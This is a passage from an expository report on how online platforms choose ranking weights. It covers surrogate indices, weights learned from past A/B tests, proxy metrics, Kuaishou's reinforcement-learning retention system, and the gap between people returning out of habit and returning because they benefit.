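Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of advertising and did not test a surrogate index. But an index fitted to logs relies on the same kind of comparison, between people who differ in ways the company hasn't recorded. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) propose using other recorded variables as stand-ins for the hidden causes. Their method reproduced experimental results from Job Corps, an American training programme, even where hidden causes biased the standard index. A platform would still need suitable stand-ins for hidden causes such as free time.

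### Biased weights and launch decisions

Practitioners reply that a company often needs only to know whether to launch a change, and a biased index can still lead to the right decision. At the workshop, two organisations that used indices fitted to logs reported that changes that did well on the index also tended to do well in the long run.

The most detailed public evidence comes from 200 past A/B tests at Netflix, which together tried 1,098 new versions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares the average result over 63 days with a prediction from the first 14 days, called the surrogate index. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was positive, negative or not statistically significant. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were also clear successes at 63 days, and these made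 up 65% of all such successes. None of the versions that would have been launched turned out to be significantly harmful.

Missing a third of the successes may be acceptable if the tests are faster. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53% more two-week tests would make up for the missed successes, and a company that cut its tests from two months to two weeks could run up to four times as many.

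Most effects in these tests were too small to be significant, so the two methods could often agree because neither found a significant effect. More importantly for setting weights, the index used only one measure. It predicted the 63-day average of an outcome from the same outcome's first 14 days, which are part of that average. The study therefore supports using early results as a guide to later ones, but it did not test whether a regression can find the right relative weights for different measures. The workshop's participants agreed that the early version of the target is often hard to improve on as a predictor, and they distrusted elaborate indices partly because nobody could explain why one had changed.

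The exchange rate matters most when measures disagree. Suppose confounding has doubled the weight on minutes in the autoplay example, from a true value of 0.01 to 0.02. The company will still make the right decision about any change that raises both minutes and saves. But even without the sound, the autoplay feature's true effect would be 5 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.01, and the company would launch it because its index score would be +0.04. A high rate of correct launches can hide this problem if most of the changes moved the measures in the same direction. The measures conflict far more often in ranking, where a formula has to weigh videos that people watch for longer against videos that they save.

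Companies may not notice such errors. Sigerson and colleagues warn that checks against long tests often have too little data to detect a failed assumption. The index's confidence intervals also tend to be narrow, especially when the measures explain little of the target, and they don't account for confounding. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) better reflects the uncertainty by replacing the single estimate with the range of effects possible if surrogacy fails.

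The surrogacy assumption suits a one-off treatment such as a training course, whose later effects might all pass through its early results. It is harder to justify for a permanent change such as a new ranking formula, which keeps affecting people every day after the test ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* adapts the method to permanent changes and reports better estimates than existing methods on two experiments at the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users.

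The workshop's participants broadly agreed that companies should learn weights from experiments instead of logs whenever they have enough long-running experiments to do so.

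## Weights learned from past experiments

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 A/B tests a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. A few of those tests last long enough to measure the long-term target. An analyst can put these long tests in a table, with one row per test and columns for its estimated effects on each short-term measure and on the target. Regressing the target column on the others gives a weight for each short-term measure.

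Learning weights from past experiments avoids the main problem with logs, because random assignment puts about the same share of people with plenty of free time in both groups of a test. The shares still differ slightly by chance, and these differences bias the weights.

### Shared measurement error

In the earlier example, half the app's users are busy (10 minutes a day now, two days a week in six months), half have more free time (60 minutes and five days), and extra viewing has no effect on later use. If the app runs *placebo tests*, in which both groups get the same version, one group will usually contain slightly more people with free time by chance. That group will have both more viewing and more later use. The results of these tests therefore fall on a line with a slope of 0.06 days per minute, which is the same misleading weight estimated from the logs.

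Real tests mix this shared error with true effects. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, work out the result for any number of measures. With one measure and many tests, the regression gives

$$\text{slope} = \frac{C_{\text{true}} + C_{\text{error}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{true}}$ is the variance, across tests, of the true effects on viewing, and $C_{\text{true}}$ is their covariance with the true effects on later use. $V_{\text{error}}$ and $C_{\text{error}}$ are the same quantities for the estimation errors. Among this app's users, viewing has a variance of 625 and a covariance of 37.5 with later use. An estimated effect is the difference between two group averages, so with $n$ users per group, $V_{\text{error}} = 2 \times 625/n$ and $C_{\text{error}} = 2 \times 37.5/n$.

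Suppose each group has 10,000 users and the true effects on viewing have a standard deviation of half a minute. The slope is then (0 + 0.0075) / (0.25 + 0.125) = 0.02, so the analyst values each minute of viewing at 0.02 days when its true value is zero. Adding more tests of this size doesn't remove the error, and only makes the estimate more precise around 0.02. Larger tests reduce the error, and with a million users per group the slope falls to 0.0003.

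The bias can be large even at Netflix, where Bibaut and colleagues compared effects on a short-term and a long-term measure across 96 pairs of test versions. The slope was about 50% steeper with one million users per test than with 15 million. Shared error can even reverse the slope's sign. People who click a lot also tend to buy a lot, but a change that makes headlines more like clickbait may raise clicks and lower purchases.

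### Ways to remove the error

An analyst can split each test's users at random into two halves, then estimate the effect on viewing from one half and the effect on later use from the other. The halves contain different people, so their errors are unrelated and $C_{\text{error}}$ drops out. $V_{\text{error}}$ remains and shrinks the weight, but the analyst can remove it too by using the covariance between the two halves' viewing effects instead of the variance. Bibaut and colleagues extend this approach with a *jackknife*, which pairs each user with the average of all the others in the same test. It works even if the noise differs between tests, but it requires processing every user's data in every test.

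Estimating the error and subtracting it takes fewer resources. A platform has data on millions of users, so it can estimate $C_{\text{error}}$ and $V_{\text{error}}$ precisely. In the example, the subtraction leaves 0 / 0.25, the correct slope of zero. The method needs only summary results from each test, provided that users vary in the same way in all of them. At Netflix it cut the typical bias by about 63%, although that figure was measured against the same method's results on the full-sized tests.

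Bibaut and colleagues also adapt a method from economics called *limited information maximum likelihood*. It is more precise than subtraction if changes affect the target only through the measures, but it can be badly wrong if they also affect the target in other ways. Subtraction still works then, as long as those other effects are unrelated to the effects on the measures. Subtraction is therefore safer for a company that can't rule out other effects, though the weights then predict only the part of a change's effect that passes through the measures.

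Sigerson and colleagues list two cruder fixes. An analyst can drop the noisiest measures, but changes may affect the target through one of them. The analyst can instead use only the tests with the strongest effects, but this fits the weights to outliers.

### Testing the decision rule instead

A company can also skip the question of what the weights should be and ask which decision rule would have gained it the most. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, do this for rules based on a *proxy*, a measure or weighted sum of measures that stands in for the target. A simple rule launches every change whose estimated effect on the proxy is positive. If true effects are normally distributed around zero, the rule's average gain in the target is proportional to

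$$\frac{C_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}}}$$

An analyst who adds up the measured gains of past winners gets $C_{\text{true}} + C_{\text{error}}$ in the numerator instead. A change that looked good on the proxy by luck probably looked good on the target for the same reason, so the total favours proxies that share a lot of error with the target. Chou and colleagues therefore use *cross-validation*, picking the winner with some of a test's users and measuring its gain on the rest.

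They applied this to 123 Netflix tests. A rule that used both a new proxy and the old one would have increased gains in the target by an estimated 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. This rule did far better than one that used the new proxy alone when past gains were simply added up, but the two did about equally well under cross-validation. Netflix adopted the new proxy.

### When removing the error makes the choice worse

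Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, argues that a company choosing between proxies may choose better if it doesn't correct for the shared error. Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the target and a shared error of 1.0, and proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. The uncorrected totals are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. An exact correction leaves 1.0 and 0.8, a gap of 0.2. The correction doesn't change the uncertainty from the limited number of tests, so the company would need 16 times as many to rank A above B equally reliably.

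Provenzano studied 262 tests at the online retailer Zalando and 69 candidate proxies for a profit measure. Proxies that shared more error with profit tended to agree better with it when the two were estimated from different customers (a rank correlation of 0.65). In simulations based on these tests, the uncorrected method ranked two proxies correctly 82% of the time. Subtracting the shared error reduced this to 73%, or 64% if the analyst also rescaled the result. Correcting only for noise in the proxy itself worked best, at 85%.

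These results concern the order of the candidates, but an analyst who wants an exchange rate between minutes and saves also needs the sizes of the weights to be right. The argument also assumes that the proxies that correlate with profit across customers are the ones whose improvement raises profit. That assumption fails in the clickbait case, and when Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulated world, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%. A company can check which situation it is in by splitting its own tests, as Provenzano did.

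### Sensitivity and alignment

A useful proxy must respond to changes too small to show up in the target and move in the same direction as the target. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, found that these two properties conflict. They examined 70 measures in over 300 tests of a large recommender, with daily active users as the target. *Sensitivity* was the share of tests in which a measure changed significantly, and *alignment* was the correlation between a measure's early effects and the later effects on the target. The early version of the target was the best aligned and least sensitive measure.

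The method searches through possible weights for a combined proxy and keeps each set that no other set beats on both properties. These sets form the *Pareto front*. At one end, most of the weight is on the early version of the target, and at the other, it is on measures that react quickly. Staff then choose a point on the front, so the decision still depends partly on their judgement.

The team tested its chosen proxy on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. The proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early version of the target. When the long-term target changed significantly, the proxy also did 72% of the time, and the early version did about 40% of the time. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, though it did in fewer than 1% of experiments in other analyses. However, the alignment figures include shared error, because the team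 measured the effects on the proxy and the target in the same users. The team refits the weights every five or six months.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two properties in one number. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect and the true effect on the target:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + V_{\text{error}}/V_{\text{true}}}}$$

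where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects. Suppose that in a test of a certain size, a well-aligned measure has $\rho = 0.8$ and an error variance 8 times its true variance. A less aligned one has $\rho = 0.4$ and a ratio of 0.5. Their qualities are 0.27 and 0.33, so the less aligned measure is the better proxy. With 16 times as many users the qualities become 0.65 and 0.39, and the order reverses. The best weights therefore depend on the size of the test.

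For several measures, the weights with the highest quality are proportional to

$$(\Lambda + \Xi)^{-1} c$$

if none of them comes out negative. $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the true effects on the measures, $\Xi$ is that of the errors, and $c$ lists each measure's true covariance with the target. The inverse handles overlap, so two measures that nearly duplicate each other don't both get a large weight. To estimate the true covariances, Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a *hierarchical model*. It assumes that each test's true effects come from one shared normal distribution and that the estimates scatter around them with an error of known size.

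On 307 tests at Google, their proxy had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for a proxy built to maximise a score used by Zito and colleagues and 0.258 for the best single measure. If the true effects average zero, a proxy of quality $q$ gets the direction of the effect on the target right with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(q)/\pi$. The three probabilities are 60%, 59% and 58%, so better weights helped only slightly. Many of the errors would be on effects close to zero, where getting the direction wrong matters little.

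### Blending a proxy with the target

Sometimes a test does measure the target, but too imprecisely to decide on that result alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how much weight the target and the proxy should each get. ("North star" is the industry's term for a company's main target.)

Let $X = (P, Y)$ be a test's true effects on the proxy and the target, with covariance matrix $\Sigma_X$ across tests. The vector $\Gamma$ contains the covariances of $P$ and $Y$ with $Y$. The two measures have covariance matrix $\Omega$ across users, so the estimates $\hat X$ have error covariance $2\Omega/n$. The company scores each test by $A^\top \hat X$, where $A$ contains the weights, and launches the change if the score is more than $z$ standard errors above zero.

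If effects and errors are normal and the effects average zero, the expected gain in the target per test is

$$R(A) = \frac{A^\top\Gamma}{\sqrt{A^\top(\Sigma_X + 2\Omega/n)A}}\;\phi\!\left(z\sqrt{q}\right), \qquad q = \frac{A^\top(2\Omega/n)A}{A^\top(\Sigma_X + 2\Omega/n)A}$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density and $q$ is the share of the score's variance that comes from error. The fraction rises with how well the score tracks the target. The $\phi$ term falls as $q$ rises, because a noisy score seldom passes the threshold when it should.

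Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the best $A$ is where the derivative of $\log R$ is zero. Differentiating and collecting terms gives

$$\left(\Sigma_X + \left[1 + \frac{z^2}{1 - z^2 q}\right]\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right) A \;\propto\; \Gamma$$

In a large test $q$ is close to zero and the bracket is close to $1 + z^2$, which leaves

$$A \;\propto\; \left(\Sigma_X + (1+z^2)\,\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

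This resembles the formula from Tripuraneni and colleagues, but it adds the target to the list of measures and has a larger penalty for noise. A stricter threshold raises the penalty further and moves weight towards the measures that the test can estimate precisely.

Chou's simulation uses

$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.08 \\ 0.08 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 8 \\ 8 & 16 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = 1.645$$

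so $\Gamma = (0.08,\ 0.01)$ and $1 + z^2 = 3.706$. Working out the inverse and dropping the factor common to both weights gives

$$\text{proxy} : \text{target} \;=\; \frac{8.89}{n} \;:\; 0.0036 - \frac{2.89}{n}$$

At 1,000 users per group these are 0.00889 and 0.00071, and at 20,000 they are 0.00044 and 0.00346. Scaling each pair to add up to 1 gives the weights below.

| Users per group | Error in the target's effect, relative to its typical true effect | Weight on proxy | Weight on target |
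| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.8 times | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 times | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 20,000 | 0.4 times | 0.11 | 0.89 |

With 1,000 users, the estimated effect on the target is mostly noise. The error in the estimated effect on the proxy is only 0.22 times the typical true effect, and the true effects on proxy and target have a correlation of 0.8, so the proxy is the better guide. With 20,000 users, the test measures the target fairly well, so there is less reason to rely on the proxy, which can move differently from the target. Solving the equation without the large-test approximation gives slightly higher proxy weights, about 0.96 with 1,000 users and 0.12 with 20,000.

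The figure of 0.11 makes the proxy look less influential than it is, because true effects on the proxy have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.1 for the target. If both had the same standard deviation, the proxy's weight at 20,000 users would be 0.56. The weights reflect how precisely a test can estimate each measure as well as how much the measure matters, so they suit launch decisions but not ranking formulas.

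In the simulation, the blend gained more than either the proxy or the target alone at every test size. When decisions relied only on the proxy and a change had no effect on the target, larger tests made a mistaken launch more likely, because they were better at detecting the change's effect on the proxy.

Chou applied the formula to 15 Netflix tests with clicks as the proxy and plays as the target. Clicks got all the weight in tests with fewer than about 2 million users per group, 52% of it with 5 million and about 10% with 25 million. Even a very large company may therefore have to give a proxy half the weight in a typical decision.

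### Too few long tests

All these methods need past tests that measured the target, and few platforms have enough of them, according to the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe. A regression needs at least as many long tests as it has measures, and many more if the effects are small. The long tests that exist are also unrepresentative, because companies reserve them for major changes and tend to stop a test early if its effects are very large, especially if they are clearly bad. As a result, the weights are based on few harmful changes, although companies most need the weights to recognise harm.

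The participants also broadly agreed that weights work only for the class of change that produced them. Weights learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a new ranking formula, and they can go out of date as the notifications change. At least one participant thought that broader measures could carry over between classes. To reconcile the two views, Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping tests by the mechanism through which they affect users.

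Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, choose the comparison tests automatically. To predict a change's effect on day 55, they find the past tests whose daily effects over the first 20 days were most similar and fit a regression to those alone. They report better predictions than competing methods on data from 196 tests at the delivery company DoorDash. But matching on early effects can't distinguish changes that look alike for 20 days and then diverge.

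The shortage of data helps to explain why participants favoured simple indices and the early version of the target, though they named exceptions. Monthly active users has no early version in a two-week test, and travel bookings are too rare to count in a short test. Early results are also a poor guide for new products and radical redesigns.

### What agreement with longer tests proves

Checking a set of weights takes fewer long tests than learning the weights, and participants thought even a few long tests were very valuable. The best-known check is the Netflix study by Zhang and colleagues, which found 95% agreement between two weeks and two months of data.

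That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always answered "no significant effect" would have agreed with the two-month results about 79% of the time without using any data. The early and late results also came from the same people. If one group happened to contain more keen viewers, it would look better at both two weeks and two months, and both results would show an effect that didn't exist. At Zalando, Provenzano found that using the same customers to make decisions and to score them more than doubled the apparent gain of the uncorrected method, from 0.249 to 0.562.

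All 200 tests evaluated personalisation algorithms, and the prediction model learned from the same members' earlier behaviour or from a similar test. High agreement under those conditions doesn't show that the method would work for notifications or prices, or would detect harm that appears after two months. It also doesn't show that the members were better off, since both results used the same outcome.

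A check can also miss errors that are large enough to matter. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) tested a surrogate index on an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The index's 95% confidence intervals contained the correct effect only 7.2% of the time, yet a test designed to detect such failures flagged a problem in just 11% of runs.

Zito and colleagues recommend checking many decisions at once by keeping a long-running holdout group that gets none of the changes the company launched based on a proxy. Because small effects add up, comparing this group with other users can reveal a loss too small to detect in any single test. The comparison also evaluates the proxy on the changes it was used to select, which a study of older tests can't do.

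## Fitting weights to user retention

Someone has to choose the long-term target before a regression can find the weights, and large platforms usually choose retention. Tom Cunningham, an economist and first author of the workshop paper on ranking signals, writes in *Ranking by engagement* (2023) that retention is the outcome platform executives care about most.

Users decide to open an app, but their viewing time can add up simply because the next video starts by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define retention as a measure of the active choice to use a platform. Companies can also record retention for every user, including the many who never answer a survey or press a like button. Retention also tracks revenue, because people who have left see no advertisements and pay no subscription. Most publicly listed platforms report a single non-financial figure in their quarterly results,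 the number of active users.

According to Cunningham's essay, executives would give up a lot of engagement for more daily users, and teams get engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. Engagement and the number of daily users often rise together. In experiments, people whose feeds rank posts by predicted engagement typically show 1% to 9% more daily use than people with chronological feeds.

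Coming back can be a less active choice than the definition implies. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest test of badges, the small counters on an app's icon. The test ran for more than a year, and badges increased the number of daily users by 7% at first and 2.5% later. A badge can bring people back without changing what they find in the app.

### Why the best weights are hard to find

Cunningham and colleagues call finding the weights that maximise retention a challenging statistical problem, with no consensus on how to solve it. Bias in the logs is one difficulty, and small effects are another. Suppose 80% of users come back the next day, and a better set of weights would raise this to 80.04%. A test that compares only these two sets of weights and counts each user once would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance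 level.

The effects are also slow. Participants in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues said that a ranking change can take around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining gap halves every 30 days, a test shows 28% of the eventual effect on day 14 and 90% on day 100.

### How Kuaishou's system learns its weights

The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes Kuaishou's system, RLUR.

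Each time the app requests more videos, eight models predict the user's response to each candidate: watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to the creator's page. RLUR's *policy*, a function that turns information about the user and the candidates into an action, then outputs eight weights between 0 and 4. The app computes the weighted sum of the predictions for every candidate and shows the six videos with the highest scores. The weights can therefore differ between users and can change for the same user an hour later.

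A session ends when the user leaves. If $T_i$ is the time between the end of session $i$ and the next opening of the app, the policy's objective is to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\,T_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes each later gap count 5% less than the one before it.

RLUR adds some random variation to the weights at every request. Because that part is random, it should reduce the confounding that spoils estimates from logs. But one request's weights have only a tiny effect on when someone comes back, and holidays, news and working hours have large ones. RLUR reduces this noise by comparing each gap with a prediction. A separate model estimates the probability $p$ that the user will return before a threshold $T_\beta$, set so that 60% of all gaps are shorter. The expected gap must then be at least $(1-p)\,T_\beta$, and the system replaces the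 raw gap with

$$\min\!\left(\frac{T}{(1-p)\,T_\beta},\; 3\right)$$

Suppose the threshold is 10 hours. A frequent user with an 80% chance of returning within that time has a predicted gap of 2 hours, and an occasional user with a 30% chance has a predicted gap of 7 hours. If the frequent user returns after 3 hours and the occasional user after 7, dividing each actual gap by the predicted gap gives 1.5 and 1. Lower is better, so the occasional user's return counts as the better result, although it took longer.

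The cap of 3 stops a few very long absences from dominating the training, but it also hides some of the information a company would most want. For the frequent user, any gap over 6 hours gets the value 3, so an evening away counts the same as six weeks away.

Very active users return sooner whatever the app shows them, and they could dominate what the policy learns. Cai and colleagues therefore train one policy for these users and another for the rest.

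Since the user's return comes hours or days after the videos, RLUR also learns from a faster reward: seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The policy minimises

$$\lambda_T\,Q_T - \lambda_I\,Q_I$$

where $Q_T$ is the predicted total of future gaps and $Q_I$ is the predicted total of the faster rewards. The engineers set both $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_I$ to 1. So people still choose weights by hand in this system, though they now choose two instead of eight. The units matter here too. A gap contributes at most 3, while six videos can easily add 100 seconds of viewing, and Cai and colleagues don't mention rescaling either quantity. Without rescaling, watch time could have far more influence on the policy than the equal weights suggest.

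### What the live test measured

Kuaishou compared RLUR with its usual method, an automated search that tries out sets of weights and keeps the ones that do best. It assigned users at random to the two systems. The differences settled after about 100 days:

| Outcome | Change with RLUR |
| --- | --- |
| App openings | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Users returning the next day | +0.053% |
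| Users returning after seven days | +0.063% |

These are large effects by the industry's standards. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), which describes another Kuaishou system, calls a gain of even 0.02% in retention highly significant at the company's scale. The test's length makes the results more convincing, since a two-week test would have missed most of the gain.

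Openings rose by more than twice as much as daily users. If the figure for openings counts all openings in each group, active users opened the app about 0.25% more often on average. More than half of the extra openings would then come from people checking more often on days when they would have used the app anyway.

Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects satisfaction, but they didn't measure satisfaction, and the gap between sessions is a poor substitute. Someone who watches for half an hour every evening has a gap of 23.5 hours, which gives a discounted total of 470 hours. If the same person spread the half hour over ten three-minute checks, the gaps would average 2.35 hours and the total would be 47. By the raw objective, the second pattern is ten times better, though the person watches no more and may have a more interrupted day. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*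 (2024) notes that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives, and each of these shortens the gap just as enjoyment does.

If angry exchanges in the comments bring people back to read the replies, the policy in RLUR can learn to put more weight on predicted comments. Nothing else in RLUR would correct for this, because none of the eight predictions is a quality score or a predicted survey answer.

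Kuaishou has kept retention as a goal. *SWIM* (2026) reports a week-long test of a new ranking component, with seven-day retention and time in the app as its two core measures. Retention rose by 0.048% and time by 0.351%, among users who already averaged more than two hours a day.

Pinterest has tried a narrower target, which is whether people go back to something they saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a prediction to the ranking formula of how likely the user is to save an item and look at it again. In a two-month test with 24 million users, the number of active users rose by 0.1%. Going back to a saved recipe suggests a purpose, and the company can trace the visit to a particular item. However, the prediction also covers people who scroll past the item in their collection later the same day. Pinterest recorded about 26 such views per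 100 saves, compared with 9 taps on a saved item within a week.

Jiang and colleagues found that people who revisited an item sooner were active on more days over the following month, but warn that active people may simply come back sooner.

### Asking people whether they will return

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta survey that asked viewers, straight after a recommended video, how likely they were to return to the app "to view more posts like this". Meta collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. It separately collected 76,263 answers on whether a video was worth the viewer's time and 58,872 on how well the video matched their interests.

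The researchers then predicted whether each person would watch videos on the app the next day. Their baseline model used 28 days of past activity, the same day's activity, the person's response to the video, and facts about the person and the video. They added one survey answer at a time.

| Model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 78.0% | 73.0% |
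| With likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With interest match | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. A company that fitted its weights to next-day return would therefore put almost no weight on "worth your time", although that question is the closest of the three to a measure of user benefit. Two videos could differ greatly in how many viewers found them worthwhile and still get nearly the same score.

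The answers to "worth your time" may add little new information. Most people give high ratings, and according to Cunningham's essay, answers to such questions usually follow engagement closely, which the baseline model already included. One video is also unlikely to determine whether someone opens an app the next day.

But the question about returning also concerned one video, and it raised accuracy by five points. A likely reason is that it is about the app as well as the video. Someone who opens the app every day can honestly answer "very likely" after a mediocre video, so the answer partly reflects the person's habits. The overlap between the two questions fits this explanation. Within a type of content, users' average answers to them had a correlation of 0.63, but "worth your time" predicted nothing extra. The answer about returning therefore probably gets most of its predictive value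 from what it doesn't share with "worth your time".

An answer can identify people who will return without being useful for choosing videos. Meta tested this by training a model to predict the answers and using it in ranking. The company promoted a video if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76, demoted it if the chance was below 0.38, and left the rest alone, rather than giving the prediction a constant weight.

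Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. This increase was small and only just statistically significant, though a two-week test may show little of the eventual effect on return. Reports of content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%, which suggests that the predictions contain some information about the videos themselves.

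Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results cover only next-day return and a 14-day test, and don't by themselves establish effects on users' longer-run value. The same limit applies to the failure of "worth your time", because worthwhile videos may build loyalty over months. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that predicted answers to at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention. Predicted answers to other surveys did not, and the result depended on the wording, the period and whether retention was measured in views or sessions. Next-day return is a poor basis for deciding how much a worthwhile video should count, even though it is easier to predict than return after six months.

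### When short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs

Waiting for long-run results has often led companies to better decisions than counting clicks. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted named three areas where an effect is more likely than usual to change sign over time. The first is games that raise revenue by pressing players for money until they leave. The second is price tests at companies such as Airbnb, where the time between booking and stay can distort early results. The third is changes to the quality or relevance of content, which matter most for feeds and search engines.

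| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from ranking for a random group | Views of posts up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
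| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into rewording searches | Users came back less often |

People need time to learn what a service is like. A misleading headline gets its click immediately, but someone who has been misled by many of them expects less from the feed and opens it less often. Facebook's result fits this pattern, because removing the penalties for clickbait and for pages built to show advertisements had more effect than removing any other terms. At Bing, judging results by the number of searches would have made the worse results look like an improvement.

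Of the four cases, only Bing's result is about whether users come back. YouTube measured watch time, and Facebook measured time spent and general activity, so their results are at least as much evidence for running longer tests as for targeting retention. Cunningham's essay says that when Facebook demoted clickbait and similar posts, most experiments confirmed that long-run retention rose, but it gives no figures.

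The evidence from YouTube's 2012 change of target is similarly incomplete. According to YouTube, adding watch time to its recommender immediately cut views by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues say that retention rose in the long run, but YouTube's account includes no retention figure. YouTube later decided that watch time wasn't enough either, because people sometimes regret what they watch. It now also measures "valued watchtime", which counts only videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five.

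Results on notifications are also mixed. Facebook gained from sending fewer notifications, but Pinterest's badges, which are an extra prompt, raised daily use for more than a year.

Retention favours quality most reliably when users can tell that content was poor. They soon discover that a video doesn't match its title, but may never learn that a political story they agreed with was false. Cunningham's essay distinguishes low-quality content from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Platforms that cut back on sensitive content often lose some retention, so weights fitted to retention alone would tend to promote such content.

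The public evidence for that claim is limited. The essay cites an academic experiment in which hiding the most toxic 7% of Facebook content reduced people's overall content consumption by an estimated 20%, but Cunningham finds the results odd and doubts the method. The claim rests mainly on what platform staff have seen in their own unpublished tests.

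## Whether people return because they benefit or because they cannot stop

A regression on retention gives weight to whatever predicts that people come back, whatever their reason. Suppose a person's visits $R$ consist of those they make because they benefit ($B$), those they make from habit or craving ($C$) and those they make for lack of an alternative ($L$). If the measures are uncorrelated with one another, the weight on measure $m_j$ is

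$$w_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(m_j,B) + \text{Cov}(m_j,C) + \text{Cov}(m_j,L)}{\text{Var}(m_j)}$$

The company records only $R$, so it can't tell how much of the weight comes from each.

Suppose each recipe a user saves leads to 0.05 more visits a week, all because the recipe is useful. Each argument in the comments leads to 0.10 more visits, 0.02 because the user enjoys the discussion and 0.08 because they can't resist checking for replies. The regression gives an argument twice the weight of a recipe. If only the visits that come from benefit counted, an argument would get less than half the weight of a recipe.

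Learning the weights from experiments doesn't solve this, because the urge to check for replies does cause people to return. Even an unbiased estimate includes that effect.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. They model each user as two selves. The reflective self knows what the user wants from a session, and they define benefit by that self's judgement. The impulsive self only reacts to the item on the screen.

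The user sees items one after another. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average, and after each item the reflective self stays interested with probability $q$. With every item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of what they could have done instead. With probability $p$, an item tempts the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self can end the session only after an item that doesn't tempt the impulsive self.

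A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $\bar v - W$. After that the user has had enough but keeps going until an item fails to tempt them, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items, each costing $W$. The expected benefit $S$ and session length $T$ are

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

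If the expected benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

With $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, the user wants 10 items and gains 5 from them. The platform then makes its content more tempting but no better.

| Chance that an item tempts ($p$) | Items per session | Unwanted items | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
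| 0.8 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (would be 19) | 0 (would be 9) | 0 (would be −4) |

Use rises by 40% while benefit falls by 80%. The platform gets its longest sessions, 15 items, at $p = 5/6$, where the benefit is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only $p$ varies, the content that maximises use leaves the user with no benefit. If the platform goes past that point, the user quits, which the platform cannot predict from session lengths.

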